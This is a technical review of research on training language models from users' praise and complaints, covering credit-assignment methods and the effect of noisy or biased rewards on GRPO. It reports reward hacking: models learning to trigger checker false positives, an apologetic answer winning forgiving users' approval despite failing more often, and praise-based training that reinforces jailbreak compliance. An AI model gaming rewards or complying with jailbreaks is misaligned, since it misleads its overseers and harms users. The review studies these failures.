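Even correctly detected complaints may be poor training data. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the value of praise by training three small language models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained as chat assistants, so almost any conversations might have helped. To test this, the researchers also trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats. The AI judge GPT-4 preferred this version to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. With two other AI judges, the advantage of praised answers over random chats was four and six percentage points.

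Liu and colleagues also found that requests that led to praise were, on average, slightly more toxic than randomly chosen requests. When they read examples, they found users praising chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. Many of the praised conversations in the LMSYS collection were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety training. A system that correctly identified this praise would therefore reward the model for harmful answers.

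The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They took requests that had led to a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once with the original answer and the user's complaint included. If complaints contain useful information, the second version should be better.

A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, compared the two versions. When its input included the complaint, it rated the version based on the complaint higher in 48% of the LMSYS cases and 44% of the WildChat cases. When its input included only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%.

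Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. For comparison, they used KTO, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely without using the content of the complaint. The table shows the results for training on WildChat. Higher scores are better.

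| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, praised or criticised (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
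| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the scores of both Vicuna and Mistral on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it again lowered both models' WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score. Mistral's large gains came mostly from imitating a stronger model, since new answers to random requests produced them too. KTO, the method closest to a reward of +1 or −1, improved Mistral, but it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

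One explanation is that the revised answers contained details the user had not originally requested. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it is not vegan, training on the revised answer teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who ask only for pasta. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess such unstated preferences may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely, which would matter most on WildBench.

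Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree that the feedback is to blame. They argue that it improves answers but that AI judges fail to detect the improvement. They extracted complaints from real conversations and used a language model to remove those that reflected only a personal preference, such as a request for a vegan recipe. Just under half remained. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the criticised answers, once with the complaint and once without it.

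Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. With the complaint as feedback, the large model fixed 89% of issues, up from 70% without it, and the small model fixed 53%, up from 26%. But when Gemini compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint, it more often preferred the one written without feedback, for both models. In cases where, according to the check, only the revision based on feedback had fixed the issue, Gemini chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

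These figures depend heavily on Gemini's verdicts. A human annotator judged a sample of 63 of the real cases, and agreement with Gemini had a kappa of only 0.24. Kappa can be low when most cases have the same verdict, so the two may have disagreed less often than a kappa this low would usually mean. Even so, this level of agreement is weak support for the claim that a fifth or a quarter more issues were fixed.

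The check also favours the revision based on feedback, because it measures whether a revision dealt with the complaint, and each model wrote its other revision without seeing the complaint. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, a revision that gives in to the user counts as a success, and a judge that rightly prefers the other revision is marked wrong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide stronger evidence with artificial data. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert one error into each, in four different ways. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive accounts. A model that was given the error then wrote short complaints in the style of a hurried user. Here the complaint was about a known mistake, and human agreement with the check was high (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised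 the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one.

The judge also missed real corrections in these data. When only one of the large model's two revisions had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time. For the small model, whose errors were easier to spot, it chose correctly 81% of the time. AI judges can therefore undervalue feedback, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often real users are right, because its artificial users were always right.

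This explains part of what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model also gave feedback-based answers much lower scores when the complaint was hidden. But it did not score those answers above the alternatives even when the complaint was included, so a hidden complaint cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues' training results are open to the same criticism, since GPT-4 did the scoring. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training as well, but they only revised answers and did not train a model.

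Their artificial data also show that the usefulness of a complaint depends heavily on what the user writes. In a smaller test, some complaints explained how to fix the error, while others said only "Wrong." The bare complaint raised the share of errors fixed by only about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one, roughly a third of the gain from a full explanation. Scoring "six, not four" as −1 likewise discards the information about how to fix the error before training begins.

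## Deciding which part of the assistant's behaviour a reaction is about

Even when the reader scores a complaint correctly, training can discourage the wrong action. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes a conversation in which the user mentions Tuesday, but at the second turn the system searches for Sunday and finds nothing. Suppose the user notices only at turn five, after the assistant has suggested several alternatives, and writes, "I said Tuesday!" Applying a reward of −1 to the latest answer would discourage a suggestion that may have been sensible, while applying it to every answer would discourage the good ones along with the mistake.

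The user may also be annoyed about something unrelated. NaRLE's sentence filter removes remarks that do not concern the assistant's task, but it does not identify which of the assistant's turns a relevant remark is about. Methods for doing that range from time windows, which suit robots, to separate scores for every token of an answer.

### Time windows and fading praise

A robot can choose a new movement many times a second, so a person's reaction arrives several movements late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that put the delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that paper chose a movement every 33 milliseconds, while a trainer scored it +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The learning algorithm, COACH, applied each score to the movement from six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before the score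 arrived.

COACH also gave some credit to older movements through an eligibility trace, a running sum of log-probability gradients that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. For scores of +1 and −1, the factor was 0.95, so a movement's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it was 0.9999, and the share took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of movements by choosing +4. A chatbot's users can't choose how far back their reactions apply.

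MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether people score an action on its own merits. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After each step, they set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every group saw the dog take the same acceptable but indirect route.

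People gave the first step of that route an average score of 9.8 if they had watched a bad dog, −18.3 if they had watched an acceptable dog, and −10.8 if they had watched a good dog. The scores were explicit feedback, since the researchers asked for them, but unrequested reactions probably depend on expectations too.

An ordinary reward depends on the situation and the action, not on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback is closer to an advantage:

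A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose, and an action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the assistant gives the good one with probability p. The good answer's advantage is then 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 when the assistant is right half the time to 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time, so praise fades even though the answer is as good as before. The bad answer's advantage falls from −0.5 to −0.95. A rare mediocre answer worth 0.5 would get praise from users of a poor assistant and criticism from users of a good one.

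COACH therefore uses the person's score as the advantage in a policy-gradient update. An older method, TAMER, runs into problems because it treats the score as a fixed property of the action. It learns to predict people's scores and chooses the action with the highest prediction. In one demonstration, a trainer taught a robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession. When the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot drove away, because this weaker signal lowered its predicted score for staying. Under COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely.

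The comparison of the two algorithms is informal, since the trainer was one of the researchers. COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. But the same problem could affect a deployed assistant if its developer pooled reactions from before and after a large improvement, because users might complain about an average answer that they would have praised earlier.

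### Comparing replies at the same point in a conversation

Time windows are of little use in chat, where a user may take several minutes to reply. The natural unit is the turn. When Feng and colleagues compare simulated users' reactions to alternative replies, they turn each resulting emotion into what they call an emotion advantage:

emotion advantage = (emotion score − group average) / group standard deviation

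If four replies get scores of +1, 0, 0 and −1, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the user is still so angry about turn two that every reply gets −1, the scores are identical and the researchers discard the group. This avoids penalising the current reply for old annoyance, but it doesn't penalise turn two either. To capture effects over several turns, Feng and colleagues add a second advantage based on task success, which two further networks estimate from complete simulated conversations.

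Paid participants also tried the finished system. They said it had provided all the information they needed in 90.9% of 99 ratings, compared with 87.8% of 98 ratings for a basic version. Average sentiment was 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the basic version. The basic version had no reinforcement learning and did not model emotions, so the small difference cannot be credited to the emotion advantage alone.

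This method needs a simulator, and even with one, following up every alternative soon becomes impractical. Trying four replies at each of five turns would produce 1,024 conversations. *MICA* (2026), which concerns emotional-support chatbots, gives this exponential growth as a reason to settle for approximate comparisons. Feng and colleagues avoid the growth by picking one reply at random and continuing only from that reply.

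### Crediting a message to the turn before it

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and operate software tools. The agent attempts each request in eight separate, complete conversations, and a program checks the final state of the database to see whether each attempt succeeded. Ordinary GRPO then compares the attempts and gives everything the agent wrote in one conversation the same advantage, so a mistake that the agent later repaired gets as much credit as the repair.

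The researchers' method, FACA, adds a separate advantage for each segment, meaning everything the agent does between two user messages. The next user message determines the segment's score:

- **+1:** the user confirms a proposal, supplies information the agent asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied.
- **0:** the user is vague, or the simulator's output is invalid.
- **−1:** the user asks for an explanation, challenges a proposal or changes their mind.

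FACA compares this score with the scores at the same turn number in the other attempts, again subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the advantage from the final outcome. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and six of the eight draw a positive reaction at turn two while two draw a negative one. The agent's segment just before that reaction then has one of these total advantages:

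| User's reaction | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | 1.29 | −0.71 |
| Negative | 0.13 | −1.87 |

A misstep in a conversation that ended well thus gets almost no credit. The reactions also provide a signal when all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail, where comparing outcomes provides none. Such groups made up 39% of the total for the smaller of the two models tested and 31% for the larger.

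Zhao and colleagues trained each model three times with FACA and three times with outcomes alone, using only airline and retail tasks. They tested the agents on nine sets of tasks from three versions of a customer-service benchmark, τ-bench. The table shows the average success rates and the sets with the largest gains and losses, in per cent.

| Test | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
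|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of nine sets | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| Telecom, second version | 30.7 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Telecom, third version | 29.8 | 53.5 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
| Retail, first version | 52.2 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| Retail, second version | 46.5 | 54.4 | 69.0 | 62.3 |

The average gains were 5.91 points for the 8B model and 10.22 for the 14B model, but they came mostly from the two telecom sets. Across the other seven sets, the average gain was about 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger. FACA lowered scores on one retail set with the smaller model and on two with the larger.

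Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are unusually informative in the telecom tasks. The user changes settings on their own phone and reports what happened, so the next message often shows whether the agent's instruction worked. In other tasks, much of the work happens in tools the user cannot see.

The researchers also tested whether the timing and content of the reactions mattered, training the 8B model once under each condition. The average success rate was 39.4% with correctly matched reactions and 34.7% with outcomes alone. Shifting every reaction by one segment reduced the rate to 33.9%, randomising the reactions' signs reduced it to 32.7%, and reversing the signs reduced it to 15.1%. The gain therefore depended on applying the right reaction to the right segment, at least in these single runs.

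During training, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%, while the share of segments with a non-zero reaction advantage fell from 86% to 83%. As positive reactions became normal, fewer segments differed from the group. The comparison in FACA thus has an effect similar to what MacGlashan and colleagues found in human trainers, whose praise depended on what they were used to.

FACA does not solve the problem of the turn-five complaint, because it assigns each message only to the segment immediately before it. A user may also challenge a correct refusal or change their mind for reasons of their own. Zhao and colleagues did not have to interpret what users wrote, because the simulator supplied a private label with every message, such as "challenge solution". A deployed system would have to infer the label from the text.

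### Scoring each token with hindsight

With turn-level credit, every token in an answer still gets the same advantage. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate advantage for each token by using the model's own ability to understand a complaint. After the user replies, the software gives the model the original conversation, the reply and an instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer given this extra information, without writing a new answer.

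The advantage of token i is the change in its log-probability:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y_i is the token, y_<i stands for the tokens before it in the answer, and o is the user's follow-up. A token that becomes less probable in hindsight gets a negative advantage, and the policy-gradient update makes the model less likely to produce it.

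In the researchers' example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose adding the complaint to the model's context lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.05. The comma's advantage is then log(0.05 / 0.6), or about −2.5. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its advantage is about +0.25. A reward of −1 for the whole answer would discourage "YES" along with the unwanted explanation.

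Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, on average, this update also moves the model's ordinary predictions towards its predictions in hindsight. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation, so they describe the method as self-distillation. The method doesn't require a reader to label messages as praise or complaint.

They trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The table gives results for two of the models. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare answers, IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The other two tests are parts of ArenaHard, which also uses an AI judge.

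| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval but declined on maths and coding, and its changes of 0.1 points on the last two tests are negligible. The researchers suggest that smaller models are less able to use a follow-up message.

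Older OpenAI models had written the answers in these conversations, so the data were not on-policy. The gains did not come from imitating those models, since training Qwen3-4B to copy the same answers reduced its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. These results are stronger evidence for the value of users' messages than those of Liu and colleagues, where much of the improvement came from a stronger model's answers. Still, Kleine Buening and colleagues did not repeat the training with follow-ups from unrelated conversations, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on what each user wrote.

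Token-level credit also does not show whether the assistant could have known what the user wanted. In another example, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and informal words such as "Hey" get large negative advantages. If the first request did not mention formality, those words were not a mistake. The model may learn to write formally for people who want a casual email, which is the same problem as with the vegan pasta recipe.

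### Irrelevant replies and imperfect hindsight

A follow-up about something else should leave the probabilities almost unchanged. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. In some other cases, a change of subject produced slightly positive advantages. This is safer than mistaking a change of subject for dissatisfaction, as the language model tested by Saito and colleagues did. But these are selected examples, and they don't show what happens when a user is angry about something unrelated.

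With 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, about half the gain it made with the selected conversations, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Uninformative follow-ups therefore did little harm but reduced the benefit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical link between their advantages and what users want. They assume that users are more likely to send messages that bring them a higher reward, with the probability of a message growing exponentially with its reward. They also assume that the model updates its beliefs about the answer by Bayes' rule after seeing the message. Under these assumptions, the average advantage of a whole answer is

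r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's hidden reward for answer y and Z is a normalising term. The researchers call the assumptions idealised and present the result as an interpretation.

Even if the assumptions held, the result would not show that training maximises the user's reward. Unlike the baselines in REINFORCE, log Z depends on the answer, so subtracting it can change what the model learns. Suppose one answer brings a reward of 10 and another brings −10, whatever the user writes next. Log Z then equals the reward for each answer, so both have an advantage of zero.

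The assumption about Bayes' rule also fits complaints badly. Long answers provoke the complaint "I said YES or NO only", so someone who sees the complaint should think it more likely that the answer was long. The method needs the model to treat the complaint as an instruction, which makes a long answer less likely. Its prompt encourages this, but the benchmark results support the method better than the theory does.

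Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, found another weakness when they applied self-distillation to tasks such as coding, with test results and correct answers as feedback. In one example, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. To correct this, they score the same answer and feedback alongside an unrelated problem and subtract part of that score, so words that would fit any problem get less credit.

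The type of feedback matters too. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared criticism of particular steps in a model's reasoning with a complete reference solution. Training on the criticism mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning had gone wrong. Training on the reference solution pushed the model to change every token, even in correct steps, because the solution was worded differently. The model trained on the criticism scored 5.27 points higher. By this logic, a correction like "six, not four" should identify the mistake in a recipe more precisely than a full rewrite by the user.

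### Combining scores and corrections

Many reactions contain no correction. "Thanks, looks good" supports a positive score but gives little information about individual words. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines credit for whole turns with credit for individual words. A language model scores each of the assistant's turns +1, 0 or −1 based on what happens next. If the user's reply contains a useful correction, the same model also condenses it into a short hint for self-distillation.

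In the main test, simulated users with three different jobs shared one assistant. They had simple preferences, such as homework answers without bold text or numbered lists. With both scores and hints, the assistant needed an average of 10.3 sessions before it met a user's preferences at the first attempt in three consecutive sessions. It needed 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Scores assign credit less precisely than hints but were more useful on their own, apparently because they were available more often.

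Wang and colleagues found that a hint could change a token's log-probability so much that training became unstable. In this test, they limited each change to between −1 and 1. With that limit, the comma in the "YES or NO" example would contribute −1 instead of −2.5, before any weighting.

### Mistakes that surface several turns later

All these methods would attribute the complaint to the wrong step if the user didn't complain about the search on Sunday until turn five. Self-distillation from the next message would rescore the answer just before the complaint. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses such delays by having the model read the whole conversation after a failure. The model picks out up to three steps that contributed to the failure and writes a correction for each. Self-distillation is then applied only to those steps.

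On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the method raised a small model's average success rate from 25.9% to 41.9%. OpenClaw-RL, which judges every turn by what immediately follows it, reached 28.3%. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) similarly reports results 4.5 points lower when the hindsight consisted only of the next observation than when it also included the final outcome and a diagnosis.

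To check the choice of steps, Yeo and colleagues had a stronger model identify the faulty steps independently. The two models picked the same step in 85% of cases where a tool call had plainly failed, but in only 57% of cases involving faulty reasoning or a lost detail, such as searching for the wrong day.

These experiments used tasks with known outcomes instead of users' reactions. With real users, how hard it is to tell which turn a reaction is about would depend partly on what they wrote. After "I said Tuesday!", the model can look for earlier turns that mention a day, but "This is useless" could refer to any of them.

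## What wrong rewards do to a policy-gradient update

Even when the training software links a reaction to the right answer, it can pass on the wrong reward. A user may thank the assistant for a recipe that fails the next day, or a sarcastic "brilliant" may be scored as praise. Both are false positives, or failures scored as successes. The opposite error, a success scored as a failure, is a false negative. The damage depends less on how common these errors are than on whether they affect some answers more than others.

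### Errors that affect every answer equally

Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and answer a succeeds with probability p(a). Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of failures that get a 1, and n the false-negative rate, the share of successes that get a 0. Both rates are the same for every answer. The algorithm receives a 1 after a correctly scored success, which has probability (1 − n) · p(a), or after a misread failure, which has probability f · (1 − p(a)). Adding the two gives

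observed success rate = f + (1 − f − n) · p(a)

The f at the front is the same for every answer, so it drops out of the expected gradient like any other constant added to all rewards. The factor in brackets scales the difference between any two answers, and therefore scales the whole gradient:

expected gradient with errors = (1 − f − n) × expected gradient without errors

This factor is the signal retention. As long as it is positive, the expected update points in the right direction but is shorter. Suppose answer A succeeds 70% of the time and answer B 50%, and both error rates are 20%. The retention is 0.6, and the measured success rates are 62% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Individual rewards still vary by chance about as much as before, so a developer needs nearly three times as many reactions to tell the answers apart with the same confidence.

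At a retention of zero, the answers appear to succeed equally often and the expected gradient vanishes. This happens if the reader flips a coin or scores every reaction as praise (f = 1, n = 0). If retention is negative, learning reverses. With both error rates at 60%, A appears to succeed 46% of the time and B 50%, so training makes A, the better answer, less likely. A developer who knew that retention was negative could correct this by reversing every reward. In NaRLE's noisy condition, where a third of the reactions were wrong, retention was one third.

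Error rates can also differ between situations. If the reader makes few mistakes about recipes and many about legal letters, training still favours the better answer to each kind of request, but recipe requests produce larger updates. Where the two kinds of request push the same weights in opposite directions, the model may get better at recipes and worse at letters.

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) was an early test of a policy-gradient method with imperfect feedback. The researchers scored each machine translation by its overlap with a human one, then distorted the scores to imitate human raters by rounding them to a few levels, adding random variation, or making them consistently harsh or generous. They estimated a realistic amount of variation from people's ratings of 7,200 sentences. With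 that much variation, training improved the translations about 30% less than with exact scores. Most degrees of harshness or generosity reduced the improvement by less than 10%.

None of these distortions could make a worse translation score higher, on average, than a better one. Nguyen and colleagues note that real errors probably depend on the sentence.

### Errors that favour one answer

Now suppose that answer B comes with a charming apology for anything it got wrong, and many users forgive its failures.

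| | Answer A | Answer B, with apology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True success rate | 70% | 50% |
| Successes scored as failures | 10% | 10% |
| Failures scored as successes | 10% | 60% |
| Observed success rate | 66% | 75% |

The observed rate for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, so the update now favours B, the worse answer. Collecting more reactions would make both estimates more precise but would not correct this error. In this example, the update changes direction once the apology causes more than 42% of B's failures to be counted as successes.

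A routine accuracy check could easily miss the problem. If the developer checks equal numbers of A and B answers and pools the results, about 41% of failures and 10% of successes have the wrong score. That implies a retention of 0.49, which looks safely positive, but pooling hides that most of the false positives are B answers.

*CleanRM* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a reward model can learn feedback errors that depend on the particular answer, and GRPO then passes the resulting biased scores on to the policy. In selected examples, assistants trained this way complied with harmful requests that used jailbreak prompts, while an assistant trained on corrected rewards refused them.

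### How GRPO changes the effect of errors

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary, errors alter the size of the update a second time. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the expected update shrinks by

(1 − f − n) × (true standard deviation / observed standard deviation)

For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p, the true standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The observed standard deviation uses the same formula, with the observed success rate in place of p. The table applies the formula to error rates of 20% in both directions.

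| Model's true success rate on the prompt | Share of the error-free GRPO update that remains |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 99% | 15% |

When a model is right 95% of the time, the standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.22, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the update from a rare failure. With errors, 23% of the rewards are 0 instead of 5%, which raises the standard deviation to 0.42 and removes much of the magnification. The same happens on prompts that the model nearly always fails. The direction of the update still depends only on the retention, provided the errors affect every answer equally.

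### A coding experiment on both sides of zero

Do such errors only slow learning, or do they also change where it ends? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied this question for GRPO, first with equations and then with a model that writes Python programs. In the simplest version of their theory, a model gives a wrong answer with probability w, which changes during training at the rate

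dw/dt = −η · (retention / observed standard deviation) · [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the size of the training steps. A positive retention makes wrong answers rarer, a retention of zero leaves w unchanged, and a negative one makes wrong answers more common. Learning is slow when w is close to 0 or 1. If the model never gives a right answer, w stays at 1, because there is no success to reinforce.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 programming problems, and it attempted each one eight times. Automatic tests determined whether a program worked, and the researchers then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained the model five times under each condition and tested it on 594 other problems. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them at the first attempt.

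| Retention | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results support the threshold at zero. They are weaker evidence that a positive retention affects only the speed of learning, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly large for a retention so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have started writing answers longer than the length limit. The software scored those as failures, which would have lowered the retention further.

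The two conditions with a retention of 0.3 gave different results, and the researchers conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. A narrower explanation may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, false negatives leave very few rewards of 1, so the standard deviation is small and the formula gives an average update about 2.3 times as large as with false positives. On a problem that the model solves 87% of the time, false positives give the larger updates. For an assistant that is usually right, false negatives could therefore slow GRPO more than false positives do, as long as neither kind of error favours particular answers.

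Rad and colleagues also left out a penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its starting version. With the penalty, training settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the starting version. Errors in the rewards lower the retention, which weakens the push and reduces the final accuracy however long training continues.

### Correcting rewards with known error rates

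A developer who knows the error rates can undo their average effect. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a correction from supervised learning. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is

corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / (1 − f − n)

With both error rates at 20%, the correction changes an observed 1 to 1.33 and an observed 0 to −0.33. A true success then earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a true failure earns 0. But the correction can't restore lost information. With both rates at 45%, the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, and the algorithm must average many of them to detect the difference of 1 between a true success and a true failure. As the retention approaches zero, the variance of the corrected rewards grows without limit.

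The researchers tested the method on simple games. In one, a cart balances a pole and earns 1 point for every step before the pole falls, up to 200. They changed some of the points to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, a standard algorithm called DQN averaged 17.2 points with the noisy rewards and 189.3 with corrected rewards. If 70% of the points are flipped, each step earns −0.4 on average, so the algorithm does best by dropping the pole quickly. A shift in the rewards does not cancel out when actions determine how many rewards the algorithm receives.

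On five Atari games at a noise level of 0.3, the correction raised the combined score of PPO, a policy-gradient method, by 80.8%, but lowered the score on one game by 36%. In these tests, the software estimated the error rates itself by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the most common one as true. That would rarely work in chat, where the same answer to the same conversation seldom recurs. It would also fail with the charming apology, because most users would agree on the wrong verdict.

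In GRPO, the correction has no effect on its own. Subtracting the group average removes the f, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 1 − f − n, so the advantages are the same as without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the errors would produce. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

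They tested both versions on mathematics and programming, using reward models as imperfect judges of the answers. The largest gain in mathematics was 6.7 percentage points, from 52.5% to 59.2%, for a small Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO. In programming, the two models tested gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The researchers used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplied every advantage by the same number, about 1.7. Larger training steps and a weaker penalty for departing from the original model would have had the same effect, so the 6.7-point gain did not come from better information about which answers were right. In a test with artificial errors, the Llama model even scored higher with corrected rewards (71.0%) than with error-free ones (65.7%). The researchers suggest that the correction may help the model generalise, but a better step size could also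 explain the higher score.

In full GRPO, the correction does change how much weight each prompt gets. It raised another small model's accuracy by 2.7 points with one reward model and 2.8 with the other. The researchers also tried correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation, which should be equivalent to no correction, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. If chance alone can produce a 3.7-point difference, the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are weak evidence that the correction helps.

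### Measuring the error rates

The correction requires measured error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training problems, about 1,500, for which they had correct answers. They corrupted half of these answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, then counted how often each reward model misjudged the correct and corrupted answers. One model accepted 2% of the wrong mathematics answers but rejected 39% of the right ones. The model for programming accepted 53% of the faulty programs. Mistakes made by the model being trained may be harder to spot than changed numbers, so the error rates during training could differ.

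For users' reactions, a developer would need people who can determine whether the assistant actually helped. Reactions were supposed to reduce the need for such judgements, although labelling a sample takes less work than labelling everything. About 2,400 successes and 2,400 failures are enough to estimate a retention of 0.6 to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, according to the researchers' formula.

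Even exactly measured error rates do not help if they are averaged over different answers. In the charming apology example, correcting with the pooled error rates changes A's observed 66% to 51% and B's 75% to 69%, so B, the worse answer, still scores higher. Only separate error rates for A and B recover the true 70% and 50%, and to measure them separately, the developer would have to know in advance that apologies affect the error rates.

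### What studies of automatic checkers found

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards from answer keys, software tests or AI judges. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. The worst results come from false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

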